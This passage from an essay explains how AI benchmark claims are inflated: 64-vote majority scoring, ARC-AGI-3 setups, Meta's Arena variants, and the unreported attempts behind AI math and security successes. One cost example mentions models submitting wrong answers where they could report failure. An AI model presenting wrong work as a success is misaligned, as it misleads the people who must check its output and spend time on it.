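| Right 50%, wrong 30% and 20% | 50% | 56% | 96% |
| Right 30%, wrong 50% and 20% | 30% | 28% | 3% |

In the first row, the middle column combines two cases. The right answer gets at least two of three votes 50% of the time. All three answers differ 18% of the time, and the right one comes first in a third of those cases, which adds 6 percentage points, for a total of 56%.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Planning for Language Models*, proved how fast this happens. Let p be the probability of the right answer, q that of a wrong one and N the number of votes. If the right answer is the most likely one, the chance that the vote fails is at most the sum, over all wrong answers, of

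- e^(−N(√p − √q)²)

If some wrong answer is likelier than the right one, the same expression, applied to that wrong answer, gives an upper limit on the chance that the vote succeeds. Both limits shrink towards zero as N grows, but they are cautious. In the first row of the table, with 64 votes, the formula allows a failure rate of up to 21%, while the real rate is about 4%. When two answers are almost equally likely, √p − √q is close to zero, and even thousands of votes may not reliably show which is likelier.

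Voting suits the AIME because its answers are whole numbers, so wrong attempts can give many different answers while correct attempts all give the same one. The right answer can then win with 20% of the votes if every wrong answer gets fewer. On a yes-or-no question there is only one wrong answer, so the right one needs more than half the votes.

With 64 votes per question, repeating the vote would rarely change the result on most questions. Grok 3's score of 93.3% therefore suggests that the right answer was its most frequent one on roughly 93% of the problems. If it almost never gave the right answer on the rest, its individual answers were right about 83% of the time on the problems where the vote was correct.

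A company can fairly advertise a vote score if a customer's question triggers the same vote, at the advertised price and waiting time. xAI told users to press a "Think" button to get Grok 3's reasoning, but didn't say that the button would produce 64 answers. Grok 4 Heavy, which xAI began selling in July 2025, came closer to meeting this condition because several agents worked on one question in parallel and compared their results. Its scores with parallel agents described something subscribers could buy, though a comparison with a rival's single answer should still state the difference in cost.

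A business can also set up its own vote among a model's answers. That makes sense for invoice totals or multiple-choice diagnoses, if an error costs more than 63 extra attempts.

### GPT-6.2 Astra on two setups

By November 2026 the leading models scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, and ARC Prize had moved on to testing models with games. ARC-AGI-3 puts the player in a small turn-based world on a grid, without instructions. The player has to work out the controls and the goal by experiment, then finish a series of harder levels. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100% on ARC-AGI-3.

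That run used a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on ARC Prize's standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the same setup. The other column below comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, a table of all the models it has tested.

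| Model | Standard setup | ARC Prize's results table |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100.00% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.72% |

OpenAI leads by about two points in one column, and Anthropic leads by almost nine in the other. The results table doesn't label the setup, but Fable 5.2's 97.72% clearly isn't its standard score. GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model from July, has a standard score of 7.78% further down the same column. Part of OpenAI's jump from 8% to nearly 100% in two months therefore came from changing the setup, but someone reading down the column would take all of it as progress.

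ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports tests of GPT-6 Astra, the model before GPT-6.2, in two setups. In the standard setup, a model sees the game and carries forward only the notes it writes. The "Provider Adapter" setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarizes long conversations. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter.

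OpenAI had argued for the second kind in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (Bigio and Sanders, 2026) explains that the standard software threw away GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the software also deleted the oldest moves. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old moves raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output to a sixth.

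The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reported ARC Prize's answer that official scores use one approach without provider-specific settings so that comparisons are fair. ARC Prize had good reason to distrust special software. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a hand-built setup that raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. Its builders had put much of the solution into the software.

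That objection doesn't apply well to the Provider Adapter, which contains no strategy for the games and uses the same two settings that OpenAI uses in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent. o3's higher score came from extra spending, but GPT-6 Astra's did not. Its 99.9% run cost $19,000, while its 62.7% run cost $26,000. The adapted score is more useful for a customer who will use the model through OpenAI's own products. The standard score is better for comparing how different companies' models perform with the same bare interface, which gives them no help in choosing what to write down.

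Both leads are small when counted in games. ARC Prize tests commercial models on 55 private games, so Fable 5.2 trails by about one and a quarter games (2.28 points) on the results table and leads by fewer than five on the standard setup. "First to 100%" is also a small improvement on GPT-6, which scored 99.95% in the same table. GPT-6.2 Astra's gain on the standard setup, from 62.7% to 70.3%, is more informative because there was still room to improve.

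ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, and the advertised 99.9% was the best of the six scores on the adapted setup. Choosing the best score made little difference there, since the lowest was 96.7%. On the standard setup, scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. Selection mattered more when Meta chose among many versions of its Llama 4 model for the Chatbot Arena, a public ranking.

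### Which human scores 100%

A score on ARC-AGI-3 compares the model's number of moves with a human baseline. If the baseline for a level is h moves and the model finishes it in a moves, the level earns

- (h / a)²

A model that needs twice as many moves as the baseline scores 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many would score 1%. Unfinished levels score zero. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the last makes up a third of the total and the first a fifteenth. A level can score somewhat more than 100%, so a level finished in few moves can make up for one that took many, but the score for the whole game can't exceed 100%. GPT-6.2 Astra's 100% therefore means that it finished every level and was, on balance, at least as efficient as the baseline.

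Ten members of the public tried each game, and the ARC Prize Foundation kept a game only if at least two of them finished all of it on first sight. To set the baseline for each level, it left out people who hadn't completed that level and took the middle move count of the rest, or the higher of the middle two if there was an even number of people.

The baseline is therefore a typical successful player, who does better than a typical player. OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's game logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games. The private games are harder, so the average there is probably lower. Even on the standard setup, GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 70.3% is well above the average tester's by this estimate, though well short of "human level" as ARC Prize defines it.

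The statement that humans can solve 100% of the games also depends on the panel, because a game counts as solvable if at least two of ten people finish it. If only 30% of the public could finish a certain game, the chance that at least two of ten testers would finish it is still 85%, so the game would probably stay in the benchmark as one that humans can solve.

ARC Prize also used panels for its earlier puzzles. Two people took the original private set of ARC-AGI-1, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that they scored 97% and 98% and solved every puzzle between them. In a separate study, 1,729 crowd workers averaged 64% on the public evaluation puzzles. But for 99% of those puzzles, at least one of the ten workers assigned to the puzzle solved it, according to *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*. On ARC-AGI-2, the harder second version, at least two people solved each puzzle within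 two attempts, while the average person scored 60%, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*.

The o3 preview scored 82.8% on the public evaluation puzzles with 6 samples and 91.5% with 1,024. Both scores are higher than the average crowd worker's and lower than the panel's, so a headline writer could have used real data to claim either that o3 had passed humans or that it hadn't.

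A panel is a sensible way to show that a puzzle can be solved. Its score is a poor comparison for a single model's, because the panel gets credit if at least one of its members solves the puzzle. The average person's score is the right comparison for judging whether a model can replace a typical person at a task. Employers who would hire someone good at the task need a higher standard, and ARC-AGI-3's successful players are closer to that.

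### What the footnotes disclose

Launch pages in late 2026 often state the scoring rule, though not always next to the score. The opening of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 without naming the setup used. ARC Prize published scores for both setups the same day, and The Next Web reported the difference in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

Some labels are clear enough for readers to estimate how much the scoring rule may add to a score. The software developer Simon Willison lists GPT-6 Astra's launch scores, including 99.2% "within four attempts" on a test of taking apart compiled programs to see how they work. A task counts as passed if at least one of four attempts succeeds, so a model with a 70% chance of success on each attempt at every task would also score 99.2%.

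Footnotes may also list tasks that were left out of a score. At the launch of GPT-6.2, OpenAI put Astra 5.5 points ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reports OpenAI's note that Fable 5.2's results exclude nine tasks on which a fallback model took over. Astra's lead would grow if those nine counted as failures, and shrink if Fable 5.2 could have completed them all itself.

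The scores a developer reports for rivals' models are harder to trace. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) compared four launches by Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from one week in September. Google and Meta disclosed that they had taken some competitors' results from public leaderboards or from the competitors themselves. OpenAI's table repeated whole rows from Anthropic's. Copying a published score is reasonable if the test conditions match, and it may be fairer than testing a rival's model with unfamiliar settings. But a developer usually tests its own new model with the latest software and at the highest effort, while an older copied score may come from a test with older software or lower effort.

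Marie also found very different scores for the same model on the same test. Anthropic's and Google's tables give Claude Opus 5 75.4% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, while Meta's gives it 68.3%. But on AutomationBench, Meta reported 50.3% for the model and Anthropic reported only 26.9%. A company trying to make itself look better wouldn't nearly double a rival's score, so the likelier causes are different versions of the test, different tools or different limits on time and spending. Marie complains that companies publish too little about these conditions at launch for readers to tell which.

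## Llama 4 and the Chatbot Arena: reporting the best of many versions

In April 2025 Meta launched its Llama 4 models and reported a score that placed one of them second on the Chatbot Arena, then the best-known public ranking of AI models. The score came from a different version from the one people could download, which ranked 32nd. Researchers also found that Meta had tested 27 private versions on the Arena in the months before the launch. A developer that tests many versions and reports only the best result will usually report too high a score, even if it does nothing else wrong.

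### How votes become a score

The Chatbot Arena began at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one or declares a tie. Willison (2025) writes in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that by 2025 investors were using the scores from these votes to evaluate billions of dollars of investment.

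A plain win rate would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. The Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that also serves for sports rankings. It gives every model a score such that, leaving ties aside,

- chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's score − A's score) / 400))

A program finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. A 100-point lead over another model means winning 64% of the votes against it, and a 400-point lead means winning 91%.

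Every score has a margin of error, because a vote between two equally good models is a coin toss. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard error as about 347 points divided by the square root of the number of votes, which is 11 points after 1,000 votes and a little over 6 after 3,000.

### Second place and 32nd place

Meta's announcement praised Llama 4 Maverick's performance relative to its cost, "with an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena". (Elo is an older rating system from chess, and LMArena was the site's name at the time.) Only Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked higher, according to *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*. Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reported that testers then noticed that the Maverick on the Arena differed from the one Meta had released. Meta had tuned the Arena version for conversation.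 Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reported that the released version ranked 32nd when the Arena added it.

According to All Global News' *Meta's Maverick AI Model Performance*, a Meta spokesperson told TechCrunch that the company tries "all types of custom variants" and that the one on the Arena was "a chat optimized version we experimented with". In a statement that Willison reproduced, the Arena's operators replied that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to please voters. They published more than 2,000 of the model's contests and promised to change their rules.

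Meta had called the model "experimental", but in a sentence that advertised the product. Few readers would have guessed from it that they couldn't download the model that earned the score.

### Twenty-seven private versions

Singh and colleagues published their study later the same month. Several of them worked for Cohere, a company whose models compete on the Arena. They combined records of about two million contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. The Arena removes private versions from the data it publishes, so the researchers also collected 5,864 contests between January and March 2025, using prompts that asked the anonymous models for their identity. The responses attributed 27 models to Meta, ten to Google and seven to Amazon. The researchers found another 16 Meta versions on a separate ranking for questions about images.

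Models can be wrong about their own origin, so these counts are approximate. Some of the 27 may also have been candidates for other Llama 4 models, and nobody outside Meta and the Arena knows what the 27 scored. The count shows that Meta had plenty of versions to choose from, but not how much choosing among them raised Maverick's score of 1417.

To test the effect of picking the best score, the researchers entered the same Cohere model, Aya Vision 8B, twice under different names. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models in between. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points either way. If those are the usual 95% margins, two identical models would score at least 17 points apart about a quarter of the time, so the gap is ordinary luck. Cohere could still have published the higher score and moved up the table without improving the model.

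They also entered two different versions of a larger model, Aya Vision 32B, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models ranked between them. Luck alone would produce a gap that wide only about 3% of the time, so voters probably did prefer one version to the other.

### The highest of 27 equal scores

Suppose a company tests 27 equally good versions of a model, each with a true score of 1400, and each gets 3,000 votes. Each version has a 2.28% chance of scoring at least two standard errors too high, so the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.9772^27, or 46%. On average, the highest of the 27 scores is 2.0 standard errors above the true score, or about 13 points, so a company that reports only the highest would typically announce about 1413.

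The table gives the average excess for other numbers of equal versions, assuming that errors are independent and follow the usual bell curve.

| Versions tested | Excess in standard errors | Points, with 1,000 votes each | Points, with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 14 |

Most of the excess comes from the first ten versions. Increasing the number of versions from 27 to 50 adds less than three points in either column, while four times as many votes would halve the excess.

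Singh and colleagues calculate that luck alone gives the best of 50 equal versions, with 3,000 votes each, an 18-point advantage. The figure should be 14, because their approximation, √(2 ln N) standard errors for N versions, gives too high a result at these numbers. The Arena's simulation gave about 11. The two sides therefore hardly disagree about the effect of luck, which is small, since a model with a 13-point lead wins 52% of the votes. The effect matters mainly where many models have similar scores, as they did around Aya Vision.

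Luck of this size is unlikely to explain Maverick's fall of thirty places. Nine models fell within the 38 points between the two larger Aya versions, and at that density thirty places would span more than 100 points. Most of the gap probably exists because the two Mavericks were different models.

### What a fresh test removes

The company in the example can remove the excess by leaving the winning version unchanged and collecting new votes. The winner came first partly because its error was large and positive. New votes bring a new error, unrelated to the old one and as likely to be negative as positive, so the new score will average 1400.

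This works fully only if the Arena leaves out the old votes. If it adds 2,000 new votes to the 3,000 old ones, about 8 of the 13 points remain. The company must also accept the new score, whatever it is. If it publishes the higher of the old and new scores, it is again choosing the best of several.

Real versions usually differ in quality, and then trying many of them finds a better one. Take an example from Singh and colleagues, in which the versions' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. With 3,000 votes each, the top scorer among 27 would on average show a score 42 points above that of a typical version. A fresh test would confirm 38 of those points and remove 4. Luck's share of the gain is

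- (standard error)² / ((standard error)² + (spread of true scores)²)

which here is about 40/440, or 9%. Luck adds fewer points than it did among equal versions, because a real lead now usually decides which version wins.

The researchers and the Arena mostly disagree about those 38 points. Singh and colleagues first estimated the gain from private testing at around 100 points. In a revised simulation, they got about 50 points from 20 versions of differing quality. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on the first simulation, the Arena objected that the result depended entirely on how much variation the researchers had assumed, and that they had failed to separate luck from real differences. The Arena also argued that helping a developer pick its best model is part of a benchmark's job.

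I find... the Arena's argument convincing as far as the accuracy of a score goes.

If a developer releases the winning version, its score after many new votes is accurate for that version. Singh and colleagues write that the bias never disappears when versions differ, but that is true only if readers take the score as typical of all the versions tested. Their complaint about fairness is stronger. In another of their simulations, a developer with slightly weaker models outranks a developer with better ones because it tests several versions while the other submits only one.

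Even if a model really gets better at pleasing the Arena's voters, the improvement may not carry over to other uses. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a model, taking 0%, 30% and 70% of the training examples from Arena contests. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena questions, the copy trained without Arena data won 23.5% of its comparisons against a Llama model, and the copy trained with the most won 49.9%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, the score fell slightly, from 66.5% to 65.9%. The Arena fairly replied that ArenaHard uses an AI judge rather than human voters, so the experiment doesn't show how far a model would climb in the real ranking. It does show that a model can improve a lot on Arena-style questions without improving on another test.

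### What the Arena conceded

In its reply, the Arena promised to state that every developer may test several versions before release, and to mark the models it had retired. It also promised to label a score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in, if the developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel.

Chatbot Arena rejected the charge of favouritism. It wrote that any developer could submit as many versions as the system had room for, and that it had helped Cohere test nine that year, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI. But Singh and colleagues found no private versions from academic labs. The Arena also said its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, though its promise to spell out the rule on submitting several versions suggests that the policy hadn't been clear on that point.

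Arena added the label, called "preliminary", on 18 September 2025, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*. It covers any model that a developer tested anonymously and then released, regardless of the number of versions, which is broader than the promise. The label stays until there are "enough" fresh votes, but the policy doesn't give a number or state that the old votes are then removed from the score. Arena can exclude old votes. In July 2026 it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four of its rankings from votes cast since the start of that month.

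Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the policy in force in October 2026, also addresses the Llama 4 problem by requiring a developer that wants a score listed at an early release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. The Arena removes the model if they differ. It did not adopt two further rules that Singh and colleagues had asked for: a public limit on private versions, for instance three at a time, and permanent publication of every version's score. It still shares the results of anonymous tests privately with the developer, who may withdraw a version before the test is finished.

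### When the highest score is the cautious one

Taking the highest score over several versions of a model can overstate its ability. This is misleading in an advertisement but can be sensible in a safety test, where underestimating the model is the greater risk. In a virology test for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic used the highest score across snapshots, which are versions of the model from different points in training.

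Suppose five equally able snapshots take a test for a dangerous ability, with independent errors, and the developer investigates further if any of them passes the mark. If their true ability is one standard error below the mark, testing one snapshot gives a false alarm 16% of the time, and testing all five gives at least one 58% of the time. If their true ability is one standard error above the mark, testing one snapshot fails to detect the danger 16% of the time, and testing all five fails only 0.01% of the time. In practice the snapshots answer the same questions and share some errors, so testing five would change these rates by less. Testing five is more cautious but gives more false alarms, which the developer can investigate with a fresh test. It shouldn't keep retesting until one score falls below the mark, since that would again be selecting the most favorable result, in this case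 the lowest score.

### What to publish with a best score

A developer that advertises the best of several versions should say how many it tested, how it chose the winner, what the winner scored on data collected after the choice, and whether customers get that version. The later score matters most because it removes the luck involved in picking the winner, so no one has to estimate it. Without that score, a reader who knows the number of versions and the margin of error can use the table above to see how much luck might have added. Even with it, the number of versions is useful because it shows whether a rival with one entry had the same chance to find a winner.

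## Discoveries in mathematics and software: how many attempts stand behind a success

When a company announces that its model has solved an open mathematical problem or found a flaw in widely used software, the claim consists of a single success, and readers seldom learn how many attempts failed. In *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao, who complained in a lecture that year: "Successes are announced and failures are not." A few developers and researchers have published the number of attempts, so readers can calculate a success rate and a price.

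### Seven hundred Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved questions, and Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester collects them on a website. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, January 2026) describes how Google DeepMind tried to solve 700 questions that the site listed as open. The company used its research agent, Aletheia, which writes proofs in ordinary mathematical prose, then checks and revises them.

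*Agent Solves Stubborn Math Problems* reports that Aletheia offered answers to 212 of the 700 problems. Mathematicians were able to judge 200 of these answers, and found 137 wrong and 63 technically correct. Only 13 of the 63 solved the problem Erdős had meant. Many of the other 50 were mathematically empty because Aletheia had misread the statement or relied on ambiguous notation.

Determining which of the 13 were new was harder than checking the proofs. Within a week, Feng and colleagues found that one "new" solution already existed and revised their paper, leaving five new ones. Later accounts give four. DAIR.AI's summary of *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* divides the 13 into two problems solved outright, two solved in part, four where Aletheia rediscovered a known solution, and five where it found the solution in the literature.

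| What counts as a success | Out of | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 63 technically correct answers | 200 graded answers | 31.5% |
| 13 answers to the intended problem | 200 graded answers | 6.5% |
| 13 answers to the intended problem | 700 problems tried | 1.9% |
| 4 new solutions, whole or partial | 700 problems tried | 0.6% |
| 2 new and complete solutions | 700 problems tried | 0.3% |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of 110, and both are accurate. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against reading 13 out of 700 as a success rate for proofs, because the 13 include solutions that Aletheia only looked up and nobody had confirmed that all 700 problems were open.

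The relevant rate is 1.9% for someone who just needs the answer, because a forgotten paper is as useful to them as a new proof. For a claim about original research, the rate is at most 0.6%. Feng and colleagues concluded that the solved problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult.

A computer can do part of the grading if the model writes its proof in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step. In a second search of this kind, Google DeepMind resolved nine of 353 statements of Erdős problems. No expert had to check those proofs for errors, but someone still had to compare the statements with the original questions. Adamczewski and Bloom did so and found that the nine statements came from seven problems, only four of which were unambiguously resolved.

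### OpenAI's ten results and its 4,000 problems

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented proofs on problems that had seen no progress for at least a decade. It called them "a selection of ten results" and estimated that the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000. It did not report how many problems were tried. Willison took the $2,000 as the price of each solution and pointed out that OpenAI hadn't disclosed how many other problems it had spent that much on without finding a solution. OpenAI's wording better fits a total for all ten, or about $200 each.

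In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts covering 372 families of results and disclosed that an unreleased model had produced them from about 4,000 attempted problems, according to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026). That is a success rate of about 9.3%. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. Full solutions alone would be about 234, or 5.9% of the problems attempted. Within four days of the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

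Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from one prompt to one agent. The 9.3% is therefore probably much closer to a single-attempt score than o3's result with 1,024 samples per puzzle was. However, OpenAI described the successes and did not say how often the model retried the other 3,600 problems.

The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech and colleagues put the cost very roughly at $100 to $1,000. These figures exclude failed attempts. If an average failure used as much computing as an average success, including failures raises the figure to 32 hours per result, or about $1,100 to $11,000. The average is also a poor guide to the most celebrated result, a large step towards the Riemann hypothesis, because OpenAI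 didn't obtain it by its standard procedure.

### Five solutions for $1,600 or for $220,000

Failures probably cost more than successes, because a model stops when it finds a proof and otherwise continues until it reaches its spending limit. Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark shows this. Bloom chose 68 open Erdős conjectures, looking for those whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. Five models each got one attempt per conjecture, with a $300 limit, and had to prove or disprove it in Lean.

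GPT-6 Astra solved two conjectures, for $218 and $247, and its other 66 attempts reached the $300 limit. The other four models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, solved none. Including Astra's failed attempts, each solution cost about $10,000. Astra solved a third conjecture in the same run for $405, but the researchers didn't count it because it was over the limit. Their software had let the attempt continue by recording Astra's spending at about half the real price.

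Astra then got more attempts, some with larger budgets, and solved each of five conjectures at least once. The whole effort cost over $220,000. The cheapest successful attempts at the five conjectures cost $405, $47, $154, $363 and $617. A company could truthfully announce that its model had solved five open Erdős problems in runs costing less than $1,600 altogether, even though finding those runs had cost about 140 times as much. All 14 successful attempts together account for about 2% of the total cost.

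Astra solved two of the 68 conjectures and the other four models solved none, but this is weak evidence that Astra is better, since luck could easily produce that difference. The repeated attempts are stronger evidence. Astra solved one of the two conjectures in all six of its attempts and the other in all four, for less than $300 each time. The other models made a total of eight attempts at those two conjectures, and all of them failed. Astra also completed 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining conjectures without solving any. As with the agents on office tasks, success depended mostly on which problem the model was given.

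### Cost per success

Suppose each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The searcher always pays for one attempt, and with probability 1 − p is then back at the start. The expected number of attempts, N, therefore satisfies N = 1 + (1 − p)N, which gives N = 1/p, and

- expected cost per success = c / p

Someone also has to check the answers, including the wrong ones. If a share r of attempts produces an answer that needs checking, and each check costs v, then

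- expected cost per success, with checking = (c + r × v) / p

Aletheia's counts show how much the second term can matter. Take 700 attempts, 212 answers and four new solutions, and suppose that an attempt costs $20. (The prices are invented; the counts are real.)

| Checker | Running the model | Checking 212 answers | Cost per new solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program, $1 per answer | $14,000 | $212 | $3,553 |
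| An expert, $500 per answer | $14,000 | $106,000 | $30,000 |

When the program checks the answers, almost all of the money goes on the model, so halving the model's price would nearly halve the cost of a solution. When the expert checks them, the same price cut would save only 6%. If the model reported failure instead of submitting half of its 137 wrong answers, that would save about $8,500 per solution, or 28%. A developer whose users check answers by hand should therefore work on getting the model to report failure before working on making attempts cheaper.

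Expert checking is laborious. Adamczewski and Bloom describe the second round of First Proof, a test with ten problems that mathematicians had solved but not yet published. Thirty referees reviewed 39 submissions from four AI systems, with two or three referees per submission, so the round needed between 78 and 117 reviews. At least one system passed on seven of the ten problems. The organisers would have to repeat the work for each new system.

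Lean makes proofs easier to check but moves some of the work into the attempt. A model may find a correct argument but reach its spending limit before it finishes translating the argument into Lean, particularly if the argument relies on standard results that nobody has yet written in Lean. Of OpenAI's October results, 42% came with a complete Lean proof. The rest needed experts to check them at release.

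The formula also gives a rough idea of how much OpenAI's August figure leaves out. OpenAI did not say how many conjectures it had tried, but a comment on the newsletter Understanding AI guesses that the ten results were at most 1% to 5% of them. If every attempt cost $200, successful or not, the average cost per solution would be $4,000 at 5% and $20,000 at 1%.

An expected cost is an average, so a budget based on it will often run out before the search succeeds. At a 1% success rate, the average search takes 100 attempts, but 37% of searches need more than 100 and 5% need more than 300. These figures assume that every attempt has the same chance of success, and if the model can't solve a problem at all, no budget is large enough.

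### Counts of famous problems solved

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, writes that AI models, or people with heavy help from them, solved dozens of open problems within a few months. On 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis, arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

A list of problems can supply the denominator that a tally of solved problems lacks. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI's October release contains apparent solutions to 90 (18%) of the 500 open problems that AI models rate highest. A company can't improve that share by picking easy problems, because the unsolved ones stay in the denominator. Feng and colleagues linked Aletheia's successes to the obscurity of the problems, but obscurity can't explain the solution of a problem as famous as the Riemann hypothesis.

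The 18% is still a share of problems rather than attempts. A problem counts as solved after any number of tries and at any price, so this is an at-least-once score with an unknown k. The score doesn't separate problems the model failed to solve from problems nobody gave it, so it doesn't measure the chance that the model will solve the next famous problem it gets.

### Software flaws and false reports

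A search for software flaws has the same structure. In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview as a leap in finding flaws and working out how attackers could use them. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave selected organisations access to the model and up to $100 million in credits to search their own software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) compiled the public evidence and found that the number of serious flaws on record at 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May.

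That rise could come from a better model or from more searching. Epoch AI points out that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had spent as much on running them, so the totals don't show how much better Mythos Preview is on a fixed budget. A single search can also be expensive. Willison mentions $100,000 in tokens for a Mythos Preview search for weaknesses in cryptography.

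The security startup AISLE objected that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. If so, a defender could run many cheap models in parallel. But a model that flags nearly everything will also flag every real flaw, so the strength of the objection depends on how many false alarms the small models raise. Epoch AI answers that Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and is better at identifying which flaws are serious, which saves the people who read the reports a lot of time.

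Whether that advantage is worth paying for depends on how much it costs to check a report. Suppose a small model and a large one both find the same eight flaws in a program with 1,000 files. The small model costs 10 cents per file and produces 300 reports, while the large one costs $20 per file and produces 12.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Running the model | $100 | $20,000 |
| Reports to check | 300 | 12 |
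| Cost per real flaw, at $1 per check | $50 | $2,500 |
| Cost per real flaw, at $500 per check | $18,760 | $3,250 |

In this example, the small model is the better buy if a check costs less than $69, and the large one is if it costs more. AISLE's argument is therefore strongest where a program can confirm a report, for instance by showing that an attack on the flaw works. But somebody has to build that attack first, and Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview had clearly pulled ahead in building attacks. Mythos Preview's low rate of false reports seems to come partly from this skill, since it can test possible flaws before a person sees them.

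The maintainers of curl, a code library that security researchers have examined for years, got five reports from Mythos Preview. One described a real flaw of low severity and four were false. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model found more than earlier tools had, though the maintainers also remarked that there weren't many false reports. Five reports take little time to read, and when a program has few flaws left, even a careful searcher's reports will be mostly wrong.

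### When the failures matter

A proof that passes a sound check is valid however many attempts failed before it. Luck raises the best of 27 Arena scores, but a proof chosen from 4,000 attempts would pass again if it were rechecked. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* accordingly calls the year's results "an existence proof" that AI can contribute significantly to research mathematics. The first success refuted anyone who doubted that a model could do this at all, and would have done so even if the success rate were one in a million. The same reasoning applies to finding a software flaw that an attacker can really use.

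This argument holds only if the check almost never passes a wrong answer. Suppose a model fails on 3,628 of 4,000 problems but always writes a plausible-looking proof, and referees wrongly accept 1% of the failed proofs. About 36 false results would be published alongside the 372 true ones, so nearly 9% of the published results would be wrong. If the model had solved only four problems, about 40 false results would outnumber the true ones ten to one. When only people have checked the work, readers need to know the number of attempts even to judge whether a given success is real. A success among many attempts may be useless to the user if nobody can tell which answer is right, a difficulty that comes up with Claude Opus 4's system card.

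Estimating how likely an AI is to solve the next problem always requires knowing how often it failed on similar ones. *OEIS Open* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind search over conjectures about integer sequences, which resolved 44 out of 492. Gemini had picked 500 from a list of 2,649 as interesting but not famous, and as good candidates for automated proof. The researchers had 492 conjectures in Lean form.

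| Search | Problems tried | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, Erdős problems in prose | 700 | 4 new solutions | 0.6% |
| Google DeepMind, Erdős statements in Lean | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
| Google DeepMind, integer sequences in Lean | 492 | 44 | 8.9% |
| OpenAI, October release | about 4,000 | 372 | 9.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, FrontierMath Erdős | 68 | 2 | 2.9% |

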